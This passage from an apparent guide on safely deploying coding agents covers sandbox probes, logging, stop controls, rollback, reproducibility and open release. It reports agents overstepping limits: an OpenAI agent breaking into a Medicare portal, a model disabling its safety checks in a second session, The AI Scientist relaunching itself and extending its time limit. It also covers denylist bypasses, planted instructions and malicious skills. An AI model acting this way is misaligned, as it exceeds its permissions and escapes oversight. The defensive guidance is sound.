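Suppose that all six of those sensitive pull requests contain a flaw, which is a pessimistic assumption. The scanner and the human-written tests together catch 50% of the flaws. The AI reviewer catches 50% of those that reach it, and the person catches 30% of the remainder. These rates are invented, and the number of flaws merged each week is

$$6 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 1.05.$$

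That is about one a week, or 55 a year. The calculation assumes that a flaw missed by one check is no harder for the next to find, which is probably too optimistic. A missing permission check, for example, is hard for a scanner to detect, was hard for CodeRabbit, and is easy for a tired person to overlook.

Now suppose that three of the six flaws are easy to find and three are hard. The first two checks each catch 90% of easy flaws and 10% of hard ones, and the person catches 50% of easy flaws and 10% of hard ones. Each check tested alone on all six would still catch 50%, 50% and 30%, but together they let through

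$$3 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 + 3 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 2.2.$$

The company would merge twice as many flaws, even though its checks would appear just as effective. In the worst case, the AI reviewer and the person find only flaws that the first check has already caught, and three flaws get through each week.

A further check is therefore most useful if it finds flaws the others miss. A check that caught half of the hard flaws and none of the easy ones would reduce the 2.2 to about 1.1. For the booking company, such a check could be tests that log in as one customer and try to read, change and cancel another's appointments. A second scanner with similar rules might add almost nothing.

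### Provenance records

Some flaws will come to light months after the merge. A *provenance record* is a verifiable record of which system, model, inputs and person produced an artifact. It lets a company work out what else the same cause may have affected. OWASP recommends recording who approved each generated change and which tool and model version produced it. A fuller record would contain the following:

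| Part | What to log |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, exact version, harness version and permission settings |
| Prompt | The request, the instruction file's version, and the bug reports and other outside text the agent read |
| Starting point | The original commit, the sandbox image and the connected tool servers |
| Checks | Tool versions, results, and who overrode a warning and why |
| Approver | Name, time and the exact commit that the person approved |
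| Build | Source commit, lockfile, build settings and a hash of the finished program |

The model name in the settings file doesn't reliably identify which version responds. In Churilov's tests, requests using a DeepSeek name that was supposed to mean version 3.2 returned answers labelled with a version 4 identifier. The harness should log the identifier returned with each response.

The harness and the build server should write the record automatically, sign it and store it where the agent can't change it. A label that people attach by hand is harder to trust. He et al. relied on their company's "created-by-ai" label without being able to see how the company applied it.

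If a package turns out to be malicious, the booking company can search the build records for every release that contained it. If a model version often omits permission checks, the company can list the pull requests that version wrote and review them again. The company can use the hash to confirm that customers received the program it built from the approved commit. Prompts may contain customers' messages or secrets, so the company should limit who can read the records and delete the sensitive parts when it no longer needs them.

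## Testing, monitoring, stopping and undoing

The booking company's safeguards all depend on settings, and an update or a missing software package can change what those settings do. The company should therefore test the safeguards before the first run and after every update to the harness, the model or the microVM image. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends regularly checking whether an agent can get past its communication barriers, monitors, input filters and human approvals.

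### Probing the limits

A *probe* is a harmless attempt at something the safeguards should block. The agent has to make the attempt with its own tools, under the same settings as a real run.

| Probe | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Create an empty file in the home directory | The operating system refuses |
| Read a dummy file outside the project, with a shell command and then with the harness's file tool | Both attempts fail |
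| Contact a company server that isn't on the allowlist, with a shell command and then with the web tool | Both attempts fail |
| Print a file that contains a masked password | A placeholder appears instead of the password |
| Push an empty commit to the main branch of a test repository with the same protection rules | The code host rejects it |

Tests of file reading and network connection each need two attempts, one through a shell command and one through the built-in tool, because the built-in file and web tools of a harness such as Claude Code run outside its command sandbox.

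The write probe detects a sandbox that has silently failed to start. If somebody rebuilds the microVM image without a package the sandbox needs, and the setting that should stop the run when the sandbox fails is off, the agent runs without a sandbox. It still fixes bugs and opens pull requests, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

Claude Code may also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, and it does so without asking in the mode that bypasses permission checks. A blocked write can then succeed seconds later, so the company should check for the file after the run ends.

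Masking can fail in a way that is harder to notice. The agent's commands receive a placeholder instead of the password, and the proxy substitutes the real value in requests to approved hosts. The deployer can write a search pattern to mark which part of a file is secret. According to Anthropic, if the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code on Linux leaves the whole file readable by default, including the password.

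Updates can change how existing settings behave. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, for example, a project's settings could override a user's decision to forbid retries outside the sandbox.

### Dummy secrets and staged rollout

A *dummy secret* is a fake key that grants no access and raises an alert when anyone tries to use it. The company can plant one in the home directory, where the agent shouldn't look, and another in the repository. It can then search the agent's branches, pull requests and outgoing traffic for both.

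The company can also use the dummy key in the repository to test the agent's judgement. It can recreate the situation at PocketOS by giving its agent a staging password that doesn't work, then checking whether the agent reports the problem or tries the key. An agent that reads the key without using it won't trigger an alert, so the company also needs a record of the files the agent opened.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends expanding an agent's access in phases and reducing it after failures. The booking company might first test the agent on 20 old bug reports whose fixes it already knows, in a microVM that can't reach the code host. The agent could then handle five new reports a week while a developer watches, and later all 60. A new model version should repeat the first phase before it gets real work. The company should keep the previous model, harness and image available in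 case it needs to roll back.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose the company makes 300 independent attempts to get the agent to break a rule, and none succeeds. If each attempt had a probability $p$ of succeeding, the chance of 300 clean results would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on $p$:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

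The true failure rate may be zero, but the test can't rule out rates of up to about 1%. At that rate, 10,000 runs would include about 100 failures. Dividing 3 by the number of clean attempts gives nearly the same bound, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean attempts.

A staged rollout can reveal common problems but is too short to rule out rare ones. The company's agent needs five weeks to handle 300 bug reports, and five weeks without a failure would still be compatible with about 31 failures a year.

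The attempts also have to be independent. A firewall that blocks an address once will usually block it 300 times, so trying different kinds of connection is more informative than repeating the same one. Repetition is useful with a model because its answers vary, but 300 copies of one planted instruction test only that instruction. The 720 failed attacks on Claude Code's auto mode give an upper bound of about 0.4% on the attack success rate if each attempt counts separately. Counting each of the 72 planted instructions once raises the bound to about 4%, and even that assumes real attackers would write similar instructions.

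### Attackers who keep trying

If an attack works 5% of the time, an attacker who can make 25 independent attempts has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. NIST, the US standards agency, found in its tests of agent hijacking that repeating an attack raised its success rate. Attacks that testers developed for a particular model also worked far more often than existing ones. A useful test report therefore includes the success rate after a stated number of attempts and whether the testers could change their approach after each failure.

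Software can do some of this adaptive testing. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, in which a language model proposes ways around a command denylist and the system tries them in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of 1,709 denylists from GitHub were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. A tester who tried only the commands on each list would probably have concluded that most of the lists worked.

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. The company should make its test tasks look like ordinary bug reports and compare the results with logs from real runs.

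### Testing one layer at a time

Rashidi's July 2026 survey found that researchers almost never test isolation and permission systems against each other on a shared benchmark. A deployer therefore can't look up whether a stronger sandbox or narrower permissions would prevent more harm for the same effort. The enforcement systems in the survey were also designed for an honest policy author and didn't address mistakes in the policy. Since real policies contain mistakes, a deployer needs to test its own finished configuration as well as reading published results.

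The booking company can run the same test tasks in a throwaway environment with only the permission rules, then with only the sandbox, then with both. This would show how much each layer contributes, at least on those tasks.

It would also expose false passes. The write probe can pass even when the sandbox is off, either because a permission rule refuses the forbidden write before the command starts or because the model declines to attempt it. The result counts as a pass for the sandbox only if the command starts and the operating system returns an error.

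### What to log

| Record | Details | Use after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Full text, time and result | Reconstruct what the agent did |
| File | Path, and whether the agent read, changed or deleted it | Work out which data the agent could have leaked |
| Host | Address, amount of data sent, and whether the proxy allowed it | Work out whether data left |
| Identity | Run, agent account and an identifier for each token | Find the access to revoke |
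| Approval | Who or what approved the action, and exactly what they saw | Check whether anyone agreed to it |

The log should record a token's identifier, never the token itself, because someone with access to the log could otherwise steal the token. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends logging changes to permissions and starting reviews with the cases where a safeguard was triggered or a person refused an action. It warns that agents' logs are long and repetitive. The company can keep a short, searchable record of actions separately from the full transcripts.

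An agent that can edit its logs can remove the evidence of what it did, perhaps unintentionally while freeing space on a full disk. The guidance therefore recommends giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person's approval for any request to delete them.

The booking company's harness runs inside the microVM, so somebody who hijacked a run might send false log entries. The company should therefore record as much as it can from outside the microVM. The host can log connections, the repository proxy can log pushes, and the staging service can log lookups. Each should send its records to a server that accepts new entries but doesn't let senders change old ones. The company should investigate any push that the proxy recorded but the harness didn't.

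Replaying past incidents can help test whether monitoring works. OpenAI replayed a small set of internal environments in which a model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model had started a second Codex session with its safety checks off, although it could have done the job with them on. The replay is good evidence that the new safeguards handle known problems better, but weaker evidence about how they would handle new ones.

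### Stopping a run

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that tracks the company's research models and can stop them. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In 35 seconds, an agent that takes 4 to 6 seconds per command could finish six to nine more commands. PocketOS lost its database in about nine seconds. A stop control can limit how far an incident spreads, but it often acts too late to prevent the first destructive command.

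Deciding whether to stop an agent can take much longer than stopping it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that, under a rule adopted in August, OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could run 300 to 450 average commands in that time. The booking company can pause the microVM as soon as a serious alert arrives and investigate afterwards, since a delayed bug fix does little harm.

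OpenAI designed Control Room to stop model output if Control Room itself goes down. A small company can copy this design cheaply by having its control service send the host a signal every 30 seconds for each approved run. The host pauses any microVM whose signal stops. The agent must not be able to send the signal.

Stopping the model's output may not end a command that is already running, or a build that an earlier push started on another server. The company's stop button should pause the microVM, cut its network connection, revoke its tokens and cancel any builds it started. Staff should test the button during a long command and measure how long each step takes.

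### Undoing changes on the machine

Several methods let a deployer discard an agent's changes:

- *Separate working copies.* Git can create an extra copy of a project's files for each task, called a worktree. Deleting the copy discards the agent's uncommitted edits but doesn't affect packages or databases elsewhere on the machine.
- *Shadow repositories.* The harness saves the project's files in a second, hidden Git repository before it changes them. A developer can then restore the files without disturbing the project's own history.
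- *Snapshots.* The sandbox saves its whole disk, and sometimes the memory of running programs too.
- *Transactional sandboxes.* The sandbox groups several actions and keeps either all of their effects or none. Rashidi cites one design that achieved a 100% rollback rate in its developers' own tests. Like any clean test, that result depends on how many cases they tried and how varied the cases were.

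Restoring only the files can cause confusing errors. Suppose the agent changes the booking rules and starts a test server, which loads the new rules into memory. If the harness then restores the old files, the server keeps using the new rules, and later tests check code that is no longer on the disk.

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduced a sandbox that restores files and running programs together. The sandbox saves only what has changed, because each step in their tests altered about 0.005% of the files and 12.2% of the process memory on average.

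1. At a checkpoint, DeltaBox freezes the layer of files that the agent has been editing and puts an empty layer on top. Later edits go into the new layer.
2. It keeps a frozen copy of the running process, which shares unchanged memory with the original.
3. To roll back, it switches to the earlier file layers and then starts a new process from the frozen copy.

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | What it covers |
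|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | 100 ms–1 s | 100 ms–1 s | Files |
| Disk snapshot (Btrfs or LVM) | 10–100 ms | 10 ms–1 s | Files |
| Firecracker snapshot | 200 ms–2 s | 120–700 ms | Running programs; the disk needs its own snapshot |
| E2B, a microVM sandbox | 1,072 ms | 425 ms | Both |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms | Both |

DeltaBox saves its checkpoints while the agent is waiting for the model's next answer, so the agent loses no time. Restoring a checkpoint takes an average of 1.86 milliseconds if the frozen copy is still in memory, and about 9.29 milliseconds otherwise.

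Dong and colleagues designed DeltaBox for agents that explore many possible solutions and backtrack constantly. In such work, saving and restoring took 39% to 51% of total time with other systems and 1% to 2% with DeltaBox. The booking company may roll back only a few times a week, so it would benefit little from faster restores. Faster saving could still be useful, because a checkpoint before each of 400 commands would add about seven minutes with E2B and almost nothing with DeltaBox.

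### What a snapshot can't restore

Restoring a snapshot resets only the machine or disk it came from. It can't take back source code that the agent sent to a stranger, an email, or a package that other people have installed. The company can make a leaked password useless by replacing it. If the agent changed another organisation's system, only that organisation can repair it, and it first has to learn about the change.

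Rolling back can also cause an outside action to happen twice. Suppose the agent adds a record to staging, and the company then restores the microVM to a point just before that step. The restored disk and process contain no trace of the action, so the agent may add the record again. Giving each outside action a unique number lets the receiving service ignore the repeat. Holding outside actions until the end of a run also helps, because people can discard them before they take effect.

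### Responding to an incident

1. **Stop.** Pause the run, along with any others that read the same suspicious text or use the same faulty version.
2. **Revoke.** Cancel every credential the agent held or could have read, at the service that issued it.
3. **Preserve the logs.** Copy the records and a snapshot of the paused microVM before anybody repairs or deletes anything. The company normally deletes a microVM when its task ends, so an alert has to suspend that deletion.
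4. **Restore.** Go back to a state from before the first sign of trouble, and remove the cause before restarting. If the cause was a planted instruction in a bug report, a new run would read the same instruction.
5. **Notify.** Tell the people whose data or systems may be affected what is known so far. This should start as soon as there is a credible sign of harm, even if the other steps are unfinished.

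The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing the response plan regularly. The booking company could rehearse by announcing that a dummy secret has leaked and timing how long staff take to find every run that could have read it.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it had already failed to get non-public data from another agency. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response to the breach from documents that the government later released.

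| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the Prime Minister's office | 92 |

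Most of the delay before the email came from slow detection. OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, which it could do because it had kept the records. It then waited about another month to tell the agency. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account, but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports the Prime Minister's criticism of the delay. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI later apologised and told an Australian inquiry that its first responses "fell short".

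The delay mattered even if the agent took nothing sensitive. The agent had found a way to make the server follow instructions without an account or password. Someone else could have found the same flaw, and Services Australia couldn't fix it until it knew about it.

OpenAI also sent its warning to an inbox for public tips, which staff checked once a day. The booking company should keep a list of security contacts at its hosting provider, code host and main customers. After a credible sign of harm, it should phone them within 24 hours, or sooner if the law requires it, and keep trying until someone confirms receiving the message.

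## Publishing the system so that others can reproduce and inspect it

Suppose the booking company publishes its bug-fixing agent and says it fixes 80% of reported bugs. Outsiders can't see the company's settings or ask its staff, so they can check the claim only with what the company releases. "Publishing the agent" can mean releasing any of seven things.

| Published item | What an outsider can check with it |
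|---|---|
| Harness code | Whether the permission checks work as the documentation says |
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | How the same model behaves on new tasks, even after its maker withdraws it |
| Prompts and instruction files | Whether the agent received hints that ordinary users wouldn't give |
| Sandbox definition | Which files and addresses the agent's code could reach |
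| Evaluation tasks and grading tests | Whether the tasks are realistic and the tests accept only correct fixes |
| Run logs | What the agent did, including in failed runs |
| Generated artifacts | Whether the code works and is secure, without running the agent again |

The company can't publish weights if it uses somebody else's hosted model. It may also want to hold back some evaluation tasks, because future models could train on the published ones.

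People who publish a code-generation system easily forget to include the code it generated. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and published every program the agents delivered. In one set of 312 runs, ten programs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores, so a table of scores alone would have put rule-breaking programs at the top. The researchers found the violations by tracing how each program used the data and reading the suspicious cases.

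### Why the same prompt can give a different program

A model generates text one fragment at a time, usually with some randomness, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely fragment, but the output of hosted models still varies between runs. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of a calculation can affect its result, and that order can change with the number of requests a server handles together. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a local model produced identical output on repeated runs when it handled one request at a time with a fixed *seed*, the number that starts the random choices.

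A tiny difference between two runs can grow over a long task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs at temperature zero on the same bug in Django. The first 93 fragments of output were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and fixed the bug.

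The researchers collected 60,000 attempts at a benchmark of 500 tasks, running each setup ten times. Each setup's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

A system's results can also change if a provider updates a hosted model without changing its name, or if a package registry offers a newer version of a library.

### Three levels of reproducibility

| Level | What stays fixed | What success shows |
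|---|---|---|
| Replaying a recorded run | Everything, including the model's replies | The record is complete, and the published harness turns those replies into those actions |
| Rerunning in the same environment | Code, tasks, sandbox, model version and settings | The reported result wasn't a lucky run or a mistake |
| Reaching the same finding with new runs | Only the claim | The claim holds beyond the original setup |

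To let others *replay* a run, the company publishes the harness version, the starting files, and every model reply and tool result in order. Replay software feeds the recorded replies and results to the harness in place of live ones and compares the harness's actions with the record. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) tested this on six recorded failures with a simulated model. Replay made no model calls and gave identical results 20 times in a row. They could also replay part of a run and execute the rest with new code, which let them test a repair against each recorded failure. A replay can't show how often the agent would succeed if it tried again.

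For a *rerun*, an outsider needs the following:

- The sandbox image's *digest*, a hash of its contents. A name such as "latest" may point to a different image next week.
- The lockfile, with copies of the packages in case a registry removes one.
- The exact commits of the harness, the tasks and the grading tests.
- The model version that the provider returned, and the date.
- The settings that the harness actually sent, including temperature and any seed, and the limits on time, steps and cost.
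- A script that resets databases and other changeable state between runs.
- The result of every run, including crashes, with the average and the spread.

The company can supply recorded responses in place of a live outside web service, but *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a new run may send different requests. The company therefore has to say what happens when no recorded response matches.

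Even a careful rerun can give different results. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the agent versions, data, prompts and machines, but the hosting services chose which build of each model answered. Identical runs still differed so much that when the researchers compared two setups on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation on their benchmark, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine full runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36.

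To let others reach the same finding, the company should state precisely which kinds of bugs it claims the agent can fix, what counts as fixed, and how many attempts the agent gets. Other people can then collect their own bug reports and test the claim in their own sandboxes. They may confirm only part of the finding. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the agents' programs on flights from a later year, the programs still beat the starting code on average, but by only a third as much as before.

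### Why five runs can't confirm an 80% success rate

Suppose an outsider picks five bug reports at random from the company's test set and runs the agent once on each. It fixes four, which matches the claim of 80%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a success rate, gives the range of true rates that fit this result. With an observed rate $\hat p = 0.8$, $n = 5$ runs and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it contains every true rate $p$ that satisfies

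$$(\hat p - p)^2 \le z^2 \, p(1-p)/n.$$

Solving this for $p$ gives a range from about 0.38 to 0.96.

The true fix rate could be well below half. An agent that fixes half of all bugs would fix at least four in a sample of five about 19% of the time.

| Fixed | Runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 38–96% |
| 40 | 50 | 67–89% |
| 80 | 100 | 71–87% |
| 400 | 500 | 76–83% |

If an older version of the agent fixes 60% of bugs, five runs of the new version can't show that it is better, but 50 runs with the same success rate as those five could. As with tests of the safeguards, the runs should cover different bug reports, not repeat the same five.

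### When the provider retires the model

Once a provider shuts down a hosted model, nobody outside the provider can rerun the original test. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) compared eight models through one hosting service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks.

*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing. Of the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, about a third used at least one that was no longer available by June 2026. Only 14% of mentions of closed models gave the exact version.

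Retiring a model also breaks the published agent itself. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied open-source applications that had to replace a retired model, and estimates that 82% of the replacements came after the shutdown date. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Some applications failed silently, including one that caught the error and then identified every dog as a golden retriever.

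A replay still works after the model is retired because it doesn't need a model. For the other two levels, the company can prepare before retirement by running the same tasks with an open-weight model, one anyone can download, and publishing that score next to the main one. Outsiders can later repeat the open-weight test to check that the harness and tasks still work the same way. This doesn't let them confirm the retired model's 80% score, so the company should say so and publish that model's raw outputs. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, but outsiders can't run models that are only kept in storage.

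### Whether published code is more secure

The argument for open release is that more people can find flaws, users can check the system's limits, and anyone can repair a problem without waiting for the maker. The evidence best supports the claim that users can check the limits. Barbaste and colleagues could read the current source of ten of the eleven harnesses they compared and check which sandboxes and permission rules each contained. For Claude Code, they had to rely on a snapshot in circulation since March 2026, and they warned that the July version might differ. Their study describes the harnesses' designs but doesn't measure which have fewer flaws.

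Published source isn't necessary for finding flaws. Rashidi confirmed four patched vulnerabilities in coding agents or the software beneath them, including the two Claude Code bugs described earlier:

| Product | What could go wrong | Fix | Source published |
|---|---|---|---|
| runc, which starts containers | A container could reach the host's files | Patched | Yes |
| GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio 2022 | An attacker could run commands | Version 17.14.12 | Not for Visual Studio |
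| Claude Code (two bugs) | A project could run code or take API keys before the user trusted it | Versions 1.0.111 and 2.0.65 | No |

The Pwn2Own contest in Berlin in May 2026 adds a more direct test, because skilled people attacked open and closed agents under the same rules. This table combines the daily results that Childs (2026) published in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*:

| Agent | Source published | Attempts | New flaw | Flaw already known | Failed |
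|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Yes | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cursor | No | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | No, but a snapshot had circulated | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Desktop | No | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both attacks on Cursor worked, so keeping source code private doesn't keep out a determined attacker. But the results don't show that open code is safer. Codex had the most new flaws but also the most attempts, and the organisers chose which entries to admit. In two of the "already known" cases, Childs notes that the vendor already knew about the flaw. The attack still worked on stage, so the vendor evidently hadn't fixed it in the version under attack.

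According to TrendAI's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), the flaws in all three coding tools had similar causes. The agents relied on ordinary developer tools with more power than the job needed, and they asked users to accept risks they might not be able to judge. Publishing the source wouldn't remove either problem, but it would make the first easier to spot.

In October, contestants at Pwn2Own Ireland found 98 more flaws across all categories, according to *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (Gibson, 2026). Coding agents were again a category, and *Pwn2Own за один день взломал Galaxy S26, Codex, Oracle AI Database* (Antipov, 2026) lists Codex among the products hacked on the first day.

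### Attackers, auditors and a flood of reports

Publishing the code lets attackers read it too, which is a real risk, especially if the publisher is slow to release fixes. The publisher should give researchers a private address for reporting flaws and promise a reply within a few days. It should then release the fixed version with a notice naming the affected versions. If the fix appears in the public repository weeks before the release, attackers can work out the flaw from the change. A disclosure deadline protects researchers and users from a publisher that does nothing. Under Pwn2Own's rules, vendors have 90 days to release a patch before the organisers publish the details, according to securitypointbreak (2026).

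Thousands of people can download a project without any of them reading its permission checks. Paying people to look for flaws helps. Contestants in Berlin earned $205,000 for ten working attacks on coding agents. The booking company can't match that, but it could pay for an audit of the small part of its harness that enforces permissions and starts the sandbox. The audit report should name the exact commit and list what the auditors left out, so that users don't mistake a review of one component for a review of the whole system. A major change to that component needs a new audit.

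A publisher can also receive too many reports. The project behind curl, an open-source data-transfer tool, stopped paying for security reports at the end of January 2026. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wanted to remove the incentive to submit badly researched reports, many of them written with AI. TrendAI says that every expert it asked who had used AI to look for flaws at the Berlin contest reported a high rate of false alarms. The contest filtered these out by requiring a written explanation and a live demonstration.

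A company that publishes its system can ask anyone who reports a flaw for the affected version and a harmless test that fails in the published sandbox. A program can run the test in a fresh sandbox before a person reads the report. Requiring a test may discourage someone who has spotted a real flaw but can't build one, so the company should still accept a clear explanation that points to specific lines of code.

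A staged release helps limit the risk from attackers and keep the volume of reports manageable. The company could give the code first to the auditors, then to a few outside teams, and finally to everyone, moving on only after it has fixed the serious flaws and caught up with the reports. It can't undo a stage, because people keep their copies of the code and weights.

### Cleaning run logs

Logs are useful evidence because they record everything the agent read and did, which is also why they may contain passwords, private code and customers' messages. The company can prepare them in five steps:

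1. **Choose what to publish.** Use an allowlist of fields, so that any new ones an update adds stay out.
2. **Remove known secrets as the harness writes the log.** OpenHands does this, Barbaste and colleagues report, by keeping a register of secrets and redacting them from its record of events.
3. **Scan the finished log.** Plant a few dummy secrets before the run and check that none survive. If the scan finds a live secret, revoke it as well as deleting it.
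4. **Replace private details consistently.** If one customer's name always becomes "Customer 14", a reader can still follow what happened. A person should check the free text, because a bug report may identify a customer without naming anyone.
5. **Replay the cleaned log.** If the harness now behaves differently, the cleaning changed something it relied on.

Some logs will remain too sensitive to publish. In their place, the company can release full logs from tests of the agent on invented bug reports. It should also say how many real runs it withheld and how many of them failed, because otherwise it could reach 80% by publishing only successful runs.

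Cleaned logs can still contain planted instructions that the agent encountered. Anyone who uses an agent to read the logs should treat them as untrusted text.

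## Releasing the agent without passing its risks to users

Anyone who can inspect the booking company's published agent can also run it. The company tested the agent in a disposable microVM with made-up records, short-lived tokens and four permitted network destinations. A user may run it on a laptop that holds login keys, saved passwords and family photos, where the same code could do much more damage.

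When publishers release an agent, they often replace its microVM with a warning. Suppose 2,000 people install the agent and 80% follow advice to run it in a container. The other 400 run it with no isolation. If the agent instead starts in a sandbox and 5% of users turn that off, only 100 run it without isolation. Both percentages are invented, but many people never change a default, and those 100 users have at least chosen to turn the sandbox off.

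### The AI Scientist and its warning

In August 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners introduced The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas for machine-learning experiments, writes and runs the code, and turns the results into a paper. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that the code had "minimal direct sandboxing" and describes the results. One experiment kept relaunching itself until a person had to stop the multiplying processes. Another saved nearly a terabyte of model copies. When experiments ran too long, the system sometimes tried to extend the time limit instead of speeding up the code.

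The researchers ran the system in "a controlled sandbox" with a two-hour budget, according to their account quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). People who downloaded the code got a warning, quoted by Jon Krohn, that the program runs model-written code, which might use dangerous packages or the web. The warning also advised them to put the program in a container and restrict its web access.

The warning was accurate and specific, but it couldn't stop a runaway process. It also reached only the person who installed the system. If a student ran the system on a shared laboratory server and it filled the disk, colleagues who had never seen the warning would lose their work too.

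Later versions gave the system more freedom. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) describes a mode in which the system writes its own starting code instead of adapting a human-written template, then explores many variations. The paper still reports minimal direct sandboxing and recommends that users add strict sandboxing themselves.

A publisher can include the container with the agent. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes another research agent, which runs each experiment in a disposable Docker container without administrator rights. By default, the container has network access while the system installs packages and downloads data, but loses it before the experiment starts. The listed limits cover memory and running time but not disk space, so a runaway experiment could still write a lot of data to disk before the default timeout of five to ten minutes.

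### OpenClaw on users' own machines

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026, runs on a person's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, as of September 2026, by default the agent runs commands directly on the user's machine without asking for approval.

Barbaste and colleagues listed OpenClaw among the harnesses with no built-in isolation, but the project's documentation describes optional sandboxes that use Docker, Podman or a remote machine. The standard Docker setup has no network, a read-only system disk and no administrator rights. These settings would make a good default, but the sandbox is off unless the user turns it on. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, reports that version 2.0 kept the sandbox off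 and stored secrets unencrypted.

Many users also exposed their installations to the internet. OpenClaw's *gateway*, the part that receives messages and holds credentials, was meant for connections from the same machine. ClawDocs' *Known Vulnerabilities* lists early counts of exposed installations: 21,639 by Censys on 31 January and 40,214 by SecurityScorecard on 2 February. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, counted more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February for the security company Bitsight. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of about 500,000 in late March, including more than 15,000 that attackers could take over through known flaws.

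The February counts agree well enough to support "tens of thousands". The March figure is second-hand and needs more caution. An exposed installation hasn't necessarily been hacked, and security companies have a commercial interest in reporting large numbers.

Some exposure came from users' settings and some from a flaw in OpenClaw. When a user put the gateway behind a *reverse proxy*, a server that passes on outside requests, the gateway treated every request as local and skipped the password check. The project fixed this, and the gateway now accepts only local connections by default and won't listen more widely without working authentication.

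*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classified the weaknesses in problems that OpenClaw users reported. Access failures, such as weak authentication or an agent exceeding its permissions, made up 35.3%, and data exposure made up 18.4%. One user had connected the agent to Discord and Telegram and found it sending unauthorised messages on Discord and Instagram. These percentages are based on user complaints, so they don't measure how often an installation goes wrong.

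### Add-ons from strangers

OpenClaw users can install *skills*, add-ons built around a file of written instructions for the agent. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 48,682 skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, and found executable code in 44.3%. The rest contained only text, but an agent with full access to a computer can do as much damage by following bad instructions as by running a bad program.

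Attackers quickly began publishing malicious agent skills. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), Koi Security disclosed a coordinated campaign on 1 February, and by 5 February investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills imitated popular ones and stole passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. To publish a skill, an attacker needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. A limit on how many skills a new account can publish would have made the campaign slower and easier to spot.

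OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, scan every published skill. OpenClaw says the registry approves skills with a harmless verdict, labels suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It also rescans active skills daily, because an update can make a safe skill malicious. In its announcement, OpenClaw called the scanning "not a silver bullet" and promised a public threat model and a formal process for reporting flaws.

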